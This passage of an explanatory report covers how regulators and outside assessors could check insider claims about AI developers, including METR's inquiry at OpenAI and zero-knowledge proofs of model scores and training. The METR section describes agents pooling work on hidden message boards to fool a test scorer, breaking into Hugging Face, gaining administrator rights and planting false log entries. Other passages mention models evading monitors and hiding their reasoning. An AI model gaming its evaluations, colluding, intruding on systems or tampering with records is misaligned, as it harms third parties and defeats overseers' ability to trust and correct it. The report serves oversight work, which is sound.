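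Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request and specify the information it wants, which must be necessary for assessing compliance. These rules protect companies from speculative requests, but they push the Commission towards the kind of precise question that exposes sources.

### Hiding the question

**Asking for more than the tip mentions** is the simplest remedy. The Office could request a list of all safety tests since January, then the full records of ten of them, including the March test. If a different group of 40 people knew about each test, the number of possible sources would rise from 40 to 400. However, the Office would have ten times as much to read and would hold ten times as many of the developer's secrets. A language model could do much of the reading, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its own transcripts, but the Office would need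 a model it trusted to report on other models.

**Routine questions** reveal even less, because no one has to mention a tip. If the Office asks every developer each quarter for its highest measured rate of monitor evasion, the developer must include the March figure in its next reply or give a false answer. California's quarterly summaries could conceal a tip in the same way if the state specified what they must contain. But a routine questionnaire covers only what its writers thought of in advance, and a developer can learn to run its tests in ways that keep the reported figures low.

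**Waiting** makes it harder to connect a question to the event that prompted it. After three months, more people may have heard the 18.5% figure, and the developer may no longer remember who attended which meeting. But the danger continues in the meantime, and records may disappear. At Parchin, Iran had more than three years to alter the building the inspectors wanted to see. A standing duty to keep test records would make waiting safer. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, although a worrying test result may not count as an incident.

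**Random inspections** make it harder for a developer to tell whether a tip prompted a check. Suppose the Office checks a developer's records in a randomly chosen 20% of months, and also whenever a good tip arrives, which happens in 2% of months. Over 1,000 months, tips would prompt 20 checks, and there would be 196 random checks in the other 980 months. If the developer blamed a tip for a check, it would have only a 9% chance (20 / 216) of being right. The Office would have to carry out almost 11 times as many checks as the tips alone required. Holding each tip until the next random check would protect the source even better, but the average wait would be five months.

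Whichever method it uses, the Office has to ask about the March test the same way it asks about the others. If inspectors spend ten minutes on each of nine tests and two days on the tenth, the developer will know which one prompted the inspection.

### Interviewing everyone

A regulator has to talk to people to learn facts that are not in any record, such as whether a manager told the team to leave the figure out of the risk report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes staff interviews among six largely separate ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and note that they have precedents. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little of the new technology that checks built into chips would require. However, Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows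 how well people who took part in a violation could lie in interviews.

Baker and colleagues have rival governments in mind, but a regulator could also use interviews to protect a source within one company. In the example, it could interview all 40 people who knew about the test, asking each the same questions in the same order for the same length of time. The source could repeat the claim in their interview, which wouldn't single them out because their 39 colleagues would be interviewed too. Others might confirm the claim. If each of the five people who saw the figure has a 30% chance of mentioning it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

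They might not decide independently, though. A company usually sends a lawyer to prepare its staff, and five people prepared the same way may all give the same careful answer. If the lawyer also attends the interviews, the source can't speak freely and may have to choose between lying to the regulator and being exposed. The regulator would have to let each person attend alone or with their own lawyer, and keep the transcripts from the company. Forty one-hour interviews with two officials in each would take only 80 hours of officials' time, but the company would know from the first day which test interested the regulator. The interviews protect the source better than they protect the evidence, so the regulator should secure the records before they start.

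### Replacing the tip with the inspectors' own findings

The 2015 inspection of Theranos is a good example of using a tip only to choose where to look. Theranos, a Californian company, had promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees such laboratories. She said that the company's own testing devices had failed quality checks and that staff had discarded inconvenient results.

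Inspectors arrived within days and finished on November 20. The agency described the visit as both a complaint survey and a recertification survey, the regular review laboratories undergo every two years. Theranos could tell from the word "complaint" that someone had reported it, but the regular review gave the inspectors a reason to look at everything.

In January 2016 the agency wrote to Theranos that problems with one test put patients in immediate jeopardy. The test measures how quickly blood clots, and doctors use it to set doses of blood thinners. The laboratory had kept reporting results to patients while its quality checks on the test were failing. The inspectors found this in the laboratory's own records, so Theranos could not answer by attacking Cheung's memory or motives. In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes,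 from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

Cheung had given the agency her name, so the case doesn't show that an inspection can keep a source anonymous. It does show how little the final decision has to rely on the tip. The inspectors could work this way because federal rules already required laboratories to run certain quality checks and keep certain records, and gave inspectors the right to enter the laboratories and read those records. An AI regulator that followed up the March test would have fewer settled standards to apply. No rule fixes how often a model may get past its monitor, so even with complete records, the Office and the developer might disagree about whether 18.5% is "rare".

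## Investigators on company premises: METR at OpenAI

METR researchers went into OpenAI in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face earlier that month. The company had asked METR to look into what the agents had done and why. The researchers were there only by invitation, whereas the inspectors who examined Theranos had a legal right to enter its laboratory. Invited investigators can read records that no outside server holds, such as the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the company decides which records they see.

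### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, 16 days after the attack ended, and spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

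OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had cooperated or hidden what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

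The team worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an internal OpenAI system, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team had to request data because it could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut that model down and encrypted it.

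At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show how common the behaviour was, because it would rarely include agents that stayed out of the attack. The team pointed out such gaps in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much weaker report.

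### What the agents did, and why

The agents were supposed to work separately on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The people who wrote the test estimated that 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, discovered that they could leave messages for each other, and began to pool their work. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

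Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group.

Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did to its servers, but not why. An outside investigator would probably have guessed that the agents were after the answers. The reasoning records are much better evidence of their motives, though such records can mislead, as they did with Claude's break-ins. Here the agents' actions support what they wrote, since most of the activity on the board before the attack already concerned ways to fool the scorer.

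### How sure the investigators were

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens (words and word fragments). A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read even one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, more than 30 working years. The team therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

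One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and when the team asked a second AI agent to review the episode, that agent suggested the summary might have been too harsh. The team noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have caught them. Using another developer's model to read the transcripts would have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model see them.

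The number of agents is more certain than their motives, because a simple search can count the board's users. To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good check because it compares two separate records, although it can't detect anything missing from both.

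It also assumes that nobody had altered the records. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights to the system that held it. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries planted by agents, apparently all as small tests. The team thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, but could not rule it out. The team describes its answers as preliminary and says it understands this incident less well than simpler ones.

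### What the inquiry left out

The agreed scope excluded two related sets of events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and after July 13 they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

That last omission matters for the insider claims about the wiki incident, since Reuters' sources said that some people at OpenAI had resisted looking into a broader pattern. The inquiry's scope is consistent with their account but is only weak evidence for it, because an inquiry planned to last two days would have had to leave out a lot anyway.

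In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues report that several researchers they interviewed described a wider pattern in which the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. They published this nine days before the wiki story broke. The remarks did not identify the wiki, but they would have given a regulator good reason to ask OpenAI for a list of such boards.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, while the public version was limited to 30 and paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check the paraphrases, but they can see where the report notes that material was removed.

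### For and against access by invitation

Critics object that a company has power over investigators if it can end the access they depend on. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

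The report on Hugging Face contains more direct evidence for this objection. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They were honest to disclose this, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different. Refusing payment does not remove the pressure, because METR also needs access to do its work.

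No regulator had comparable access at the time. The METR team finished its third visit before the EU's AI Office had sent its first formal request. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, but the company twice supplied more data that could have made them worse. Tests of a finished model would not have replaced these visits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

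Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that a damaging finding deserves a lot of weight when investigators confirm it despite the company's control over scope and wording. If they find nothing, a verifier has to check whether their scope would have covered the evidence.

### From one inquiry to standing arrangements

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR.

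Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

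Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can still withhold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the categories announced in October allowed. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust, as did readers of the IAEA's reports on Iran.

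OpenAI's version followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

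| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | What the company can redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August | Agreed beforehand; OpenAI set the dates | Any non-public information | METR |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Broad remit covering risks, incidents and practices | Narrow categories under the announced terms | METR, with no company veto |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI and METR agree on a training run; METR sets priorities within it | Confidential information | METR |
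| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed topics | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo Research, with limits on what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed review of selected alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce, but only about released models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed work on monitoring and debugging training | Confidential information | Goodfire, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

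Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

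The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits verifying claims like those in Axios' November report. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was hard to control, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public.

More outside checks may follow. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. According to Anthropic's summary of the Accord, companies pledged to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from a paperwork review to a team with access to the models. OpenAI already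 presents its November pilot as a way to meet its commitments, so the deadline may change little at OpenAI. For checking an insider claim, the important details are whether an auditor can add a question after the contract is signed and can publish the answer.

### Could an assessor follow up an anonymous tip?

An assessor inside the company can sometimes check a tip without asking anyone about it. If the METR team had received a tip in August about a particular agent on July 11, they could have looked for its transcript among the 1,300 they already had, without making a new request that OpenAI could trace. A tip about the training incidents in May would have been out of scope, and asking OpenAI to extend the scope would have shown that someone had tipped the team off.

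However, assessors do most of this work on the company's equipment. Anthropic issued laptops to METR's team, and OpenAI supplies devices for Transluce. A company that logged assessors' searches could notice a sudden interest in one test, so they would have to search for several other tests in the same way, as with the AI Office's requests.

Some tips bear on questions that assessors are already asking. One claim Apollo Research will examine is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its controls. An insider's tip that models hide such reasoning would contradict that claim, so Apollo could use the tip to decide where to look without mentioning it. METR could do the same at OpenAI if the tip concerned the training run it is assessing. At Anthropic, METR's remit is wide enough to cover most claims about risk.

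Talking to an assessor in person is riskier, and how risky depends on the company's rules. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which rules out a confidential tip. OpenAI notes that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but the request would give the company the person's name. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Independent evidence is better for the source, because asking OpenAI for confirmation reveals that somebody raised the matter.

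Suppose 40 people know about a worrying test and eight of them are on the approved list. If assessors ask about the test after interviewing people on the list, the company will suspect those eight first, so an approved list can make a source easier to identify than if the assessors had interviewed nobody. If all 40 talk to the assessors as part of their normal work, as Anthropic's terms seem to encourage, the anonymity set stays at 40.

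OpenAI fired three safety staff around the end of September, which has probably made employees more cautious. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on the company's investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the reason she was given concerned her access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it.

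OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak could have shared something he was not allowed to, or OpenAI could have used an ordinary disclosure as a pretext. Either way, an employee who sees the official contact lose his job has reason to doubt that an unofficial conversation would be safe. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work. OpenAI did not do so, although the access it granted in November was narrower than Altman had promised.

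OpenAI has an anonymous reporting line for staff, and a published version of its policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2024) prohibits personnel from trying to identify anyone who uses the line anonymously. As written, that rule does not cover an employee who speaks to an outside assessor. OpenAI could add a sentence extending it to employees who do. Until then, a source at OpenAI would be safer sending the assessor a tip from outside the company, through a lawyer, and letting the assessor look for the evidence as part of a wider search.

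## Zero-knowledge proofs about a trained model: zkLLMPoT

METR's researchers had to go to OpenAI's offices because the transcripts were there. If an insider's claim is about a model's test score, the developer could in principle prove the score to people who never enter its offices or see the model's weights.

Suppose an employee tells a regulator that a checkpoint from March scored 71% on a 200-question multiple-choice test about breaking into computer networks. The developer's policy requires extra security for any model that scores above 60%, and its risk report gives a score of 48%. The regulator could settle the matter by testing the weights itself, but the developer will not want to hand them over. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that the developer instead run the test and provide a zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct.

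### Committing before the questions arrive

The exchange has five steps:

1. The regulator decides how to calculate the score. The developer turns that calculation and the model's architecture into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the checkpoint's weights.
3. The regulator chooses the questions and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model on the questions, states the score and produces a proof.
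5. The regulator checks the proof against the equations, the commitment, the questions and the score.

The regulator has to keep its 200 questions secret until the developer has made the commitment. A developer that saw them earlier could train a copy of the model to get them wrong and commit to the copy, and the proof would be valid because the copy does score badly. Liang and colleagues worry about the opposite trick, in which a company tunes a weak model to do well on a known test. Revealing the questions only after the commitment prevents both. To claim a false score after that, the developer would have to break the cryptography, with about a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of success.

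The order does not stop a developer from guessing the subject. If the regulator announces in step 1 that it will ask about breaking into networks, the developer can train a copy to fail at the whole subject. The regulator can avoid this by choosing a score that works for any text, such as the loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. If that probability is *p*, the loss for the token is −ln *p*, which is 0.22 when *p* is 80% and 1.39 when *p* is 25%.

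A loss can't be compared with the leaked 71%, so the regulator might prefer a final step that counts correct answers on any multiple-choice test. The design lets the verifier choose this step, although Liang and colleagues don't include counting correct answers among their examples.

Scores on new questions also vary by chance. If the new questions are as hard as the originals, a model whose true accuracy is 71% will usually score between 65% and 77% on 200 of them, and one whose true accuracy is 48% will usually score between 41% and 55%. These ranges don't overlap, so 200 questions are enough to distinguish the employee's account from the risk report. The regulator can use each set of questions only for checkpoints the developer has already committed to, because the developer could train later ones to fail it.

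### How to check a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). The model multiplies a table *X*, which represents the text, by a table of weights *W* to get a new table *Y*. For example:

| | *X* | *W* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Row 2 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

Each entry of *Y* combines a row of *X* with a column of *W*. The first is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The regulator could check all four entries this way, but real tables have millions. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut that tests the whole of *Y* at once with a single random number:

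1. The developer commits to *X*, *W* and *Y*.
2. The regulator picks a random number, say 10, and uses its powers to combine the entries of *Y*: 19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539.
3. The same number combines each column of *X* (1 + 3 × 100 = 301 and 2 + 4 × 100 = 402) and each row of *W* (5 + 6 × 10 = 65 and 7 + 8 × 10 = 87).
4. If *Y* is right, 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 must also equal 54,539, and it does.

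If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, the total in step 2 would have been 54,549. But if it had known the random number would be 10, it could have changed 19 to 29 and 22 to 21 without changing the total. Here too, the commitment has to come before the challenge. Once *Y* is fixed, a wrong version can pass for at most three values of the random number, and a real system picks from about 2²⁵⁵ possible values.

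The check saves a lot of work on big tables. Multiplying a 512 × 2,048 table by a 2,048 × 2,048 one takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 6 million.

The regulator still cannot do step 4 alone, because *X* and *W* are secret. zkLLMPoT combines the entries in a slightly different way and then uses a method called sumcheck, which replaces a long sum with a question about a single point. In the example, the developer draws a straight line through 301 and 402 and another through 65 and 87, and multiplies the two:

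(301 + 101*x*)(65 + 22*x*) = 19,565 + 13,187*x* + 2,222*x*²

This formula gives the two products from step 4 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The developer sends the right-hand side, and the regulator checks that those two values add up to 54,539. The regulator then picks another random number, say *x* = 3, where the formula gives 79,124. The developer must then show that the two lines have the values 604 and 131 at *x* = 3, since 604 × 131 = 79,124.

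The 131 depends only on the weights, and the developer can prove it from the commitment without revealing any single weight. The 604 depends only on *X*, the output of the previous layer, so the developer proves it by repeating the procedure for that layer, and so on back to the questions, which the regulator has. If the sum has 2,048 terms instead of two, sumcheck takes 11 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left. The real protocol also works with remainders after division by a very large prime, and it masks the numbers the developer sends so that they do not gradually reveal the weights.

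For steps in a model that are not multiplications, the two sides use a public table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. The regulator itself has to calculate the table, because otherwise the developer could choose which outputs the proof accepts.

### From 13 billion weights to a frontier model

Liang and colleagues report proving times on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, for a text of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. Proving takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138–206 seconds, but the developer does this only once per checkpoint. If each of the 200 questions needed its own 512-token run, proving would take a little over seven hours for a 13-billion-weight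 model.

Liang and colleagues timed only the main operations, one by one, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the results. They estimated the times for some non-linear steps from measurements at other sizes. They did not time a complete proof, from questions to score, for a real model. The proof also covers a copy of the weights rounded for whole-number arithmetic, so the score could differ slightly from that of the model the company runs.

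Software bugs may be a bigger risk than weaknesses in the mathematics. In their November survey of proof costs, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a reworked public version of zkLLM, an earlier system for proving a model's output. Its proofs still passed when only the weights were changed, because the code did not tie the weights to the result. A regulator should have someone try to cheat the software before relying on it.

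Proofs are slow to generate because the developer has to account for every intermediate result, and because proofs use numbers up to 256 bits long, while AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM on one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, proving the layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

The fastest system in their survey, from a company called Attestable, proves the output of Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens per second on one newer chip. At that rate, 200 questions of 100 tokens each would take just over six minutes. Wang has tried proving parts of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. On one workstation, the proof for a single step that encodes word positions took 19,275 seconds, or more than five hours, and converting the model to whole numbers expanded it from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.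 For a short test, the remaining obstacles to proving a frontier model's output appear to be engineering and money.

### Is it the March checkpoint?

A commitment does not show where the weights came from. The developer in the example could commit to an earlier, weaker checkpoint from the same training run and truthfully prove that it scored 48%. Xia and colleagues describe a more extreme attack, in which a company chooses weights that keep a large model's architecture and size but reduce its calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still passes.

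A bad result is therefore much more informative than a good one. If the committed checkpoint scores 70%, the regulator can believe it, since no developer would substitute a more dangerous model for a safer one. A score of 48% clears the developer only if the regulator can confirm that the committed checkpoint is the one the employee meant.

The best way to make that connection is to require commitments before anyone complains. If the developer had to commit to every checkpoint on the day it saved it, the regulator could pick the ones from March, and the developer would have had to plan any substitution in advance. A commitment takes 124–142 seconds per billion weights, by Liang and colleagues' figures. For a trillion weights, that is about a day and a half on one chip, or a few minutes if the developer could split the work evenly among a thousand. The developer could still have committed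 to a false file in March. Ruling that out would require comparing the commitments with records of what the developer's chips were doing.

A source who can read the checkpoint file could send the regulator its hash, and the developer would then have to prove that the committed weights produce the same hash. This would take an additional proof because zkLLMPoT's commitment is not an ordinary file hash. Sending the hash would also risk identifying the source, since few people can usually open the weights of an unreleased model.

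A transcript from the March test could also help link the committed model to the one tested. Models tend to assign higher probability to their own writing than other models do, so the regulator could include the transcript among its texts and check the loss. A high loss would suggest that the developer had committed to the wrong model. A low loss would be weaker evidence, because other checkpoints from the same run would probably have a low loss on it too. The developer would also see the transcript and know that someone had leaked it.

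### Knowing the answers and doing the job

An insider who calls a model dangerous usually means that it can carry out an attack, not just answer questions about one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what a company adds after training, such as tools, memory and repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time, giving it 50 independent attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but doesn't change its score on fixed text.

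A developer could instead prove a whole agent run. The transcripts METR read at OpenAI were often several million tokens long. At Attestable's rate, proving a run of three million tokens would take about 16 hours, which is slow but possible, at least for a model of that size. The proof would show that the committed model had written those tokens, but not that the servers it was attacking had sent the replies in the transcript. To verify the replies, the regulator would have to run the servers itself or have someone it trusts sign them.

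A low score can also mean that the model refuses to answer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can often undo or bypass that training. The regulator should therefore also ask for a proof about the checkpoint from just before the refusal training. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### Why the developer would take part

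Only the developer can produce the proof, so the method works only if the developer agrees or the law compels it to. A falsely accused company has a good reason to volunteer, because it could answer the accusation without revealing its weights. A company that is hiding something could refuse by saying that the technology isn't ready. That is currently a fair answer for a frontier model, so a regulator shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

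The EU's AI Office could more simply ask the 200 questions through the model's API, but it couldn't be sure which model was answering. A proof for a few randomly chosen answers could show that they came from the committed weights, with a fraction of the computation needed to prove all 200.

Taking part would also require the developer to give up some secrecy. zkLLMPoT hides the weights, but both sides have to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic's agreement with METR allows the company to redact. Hiding the tip in a broader request would also make the proof take longer, since proving scores from ten checkpoints takes ten times as long as proving a score from one.

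Sealed hardware can produce a score with much less computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the verifier wants to trust only cryptography, and sealed hardware when the parties are willing to trust the chip.

### Proving how the model was trained

Suppose the employee adds that the developer trained the March checkpoint on detailed accounts of real break-ins, although its public documents say it filtered such material out. A test score can't show whether this is true, since the model might have learned the same things from other data. The developer would need to prove something about the training itself.

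*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that covers the whole training process. The developer commits to a dataset and proves that each training step followed from the one before, so the final proof shows that the committed model came from training on that dataset. The proof is about 1.4 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the number of steps, but producing it is slow. For an image model with 10 million weights, proving each step took 22 minutes, or about 15 in a later version that Liang and colleagues cite. A million steps at the faster rate would take 28 years, and frontier models can have 100,000 times as many weights.

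Kaizen's proof would not show whether the employee's claim is true, because it does not show what is in the dataset. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which can also prove facts about the data. After proving the training, the developer accepts a program, runs it on the committed data and weights, and proves that the output is correct. The regulator could send a program that counts how many documents match a list of known break-in reports. The developer could not simply leave those documents out of the commitment, because training without them would have produced different weights.

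For a small image model, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit can cost as little as $10 for a recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated data. A developer that reworded the break-in reports before training could pass a test that looks for exact matches.

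Proving only the last phase of training takes less computation than proving all of it. Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove that a model came from a public starting model through a declared procedure and a committed dataset. At 16.8–31.2 seconds per step, 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Such a proof could help if the break-in reports were part of the fine-tuning data. But frontier developers don't publish their starting models, so the regulator would have to accept a commitment to one, and would learn nothing about the data used in the earlier, much longer phase of training.

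| System | What a valid proof certifies | Model in the tests | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | A committed model gets a stated score on text the verifier chose | Up to 13 billion weights, operations timed separately | 41–131 seconds per 512-token text for 1.1–13 billion weights |
| Kaizen | A committed model came from training on a committed dataset | 10 million weights | 15–22 minutes per training step |
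| ZkAudit | The same, plus the answer to a question about the data or weights | 3.5 million weights | 47.5–328 seconds per image in each step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A model came from a public one through declared fine-tuning on a committed dataset | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |

The times are not directly comparable because the teams used different hardware and models. A proof can also be impossible to run for lack of memory. Xia and colleagues found that a 40-gigabyte chip had too little memory to prove one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens, while an 80-gigabyte chip finished the proof in 327 seconds.

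Full proofs of frontier training are far too expensive to be practical. Baker and colleagues estimated that such a proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed avoiding most of this work by proving only a sample. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run, and an auditor would later pick steps at random for the developer to prove. Within a chosen step, the auditor might check 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from one table. If the developer had falsified 1% of the table, the auditor's chance of missing every false number would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor is more likely to miss false steps. If 1% of the steps were false and the auditor picked 100, there would be a 37% chance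 of missing them all.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working version is about three years away. So far it is a design with 13 open problems. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest models, or reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. It also needs independent evidence, such as data from a device that records traffic between the developer's computers, because a developer could otherwise commit to a consistent record of a run that never happened. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that relies first on checks on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B".

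### Which claims can become equations

A developer can prove a claim about training only if the claim can be written as a calculation on committed data. Total computing power is the easiest case. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the developer commits to a limit before training starts, each training step adds its operations to a running total, and the proof fails if the total passes the limit.

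| What an insider might say | What the developer could try to prove | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The run used more computing power than reported | The committed run stayed below a stated number of operations | Whether there were other runs |
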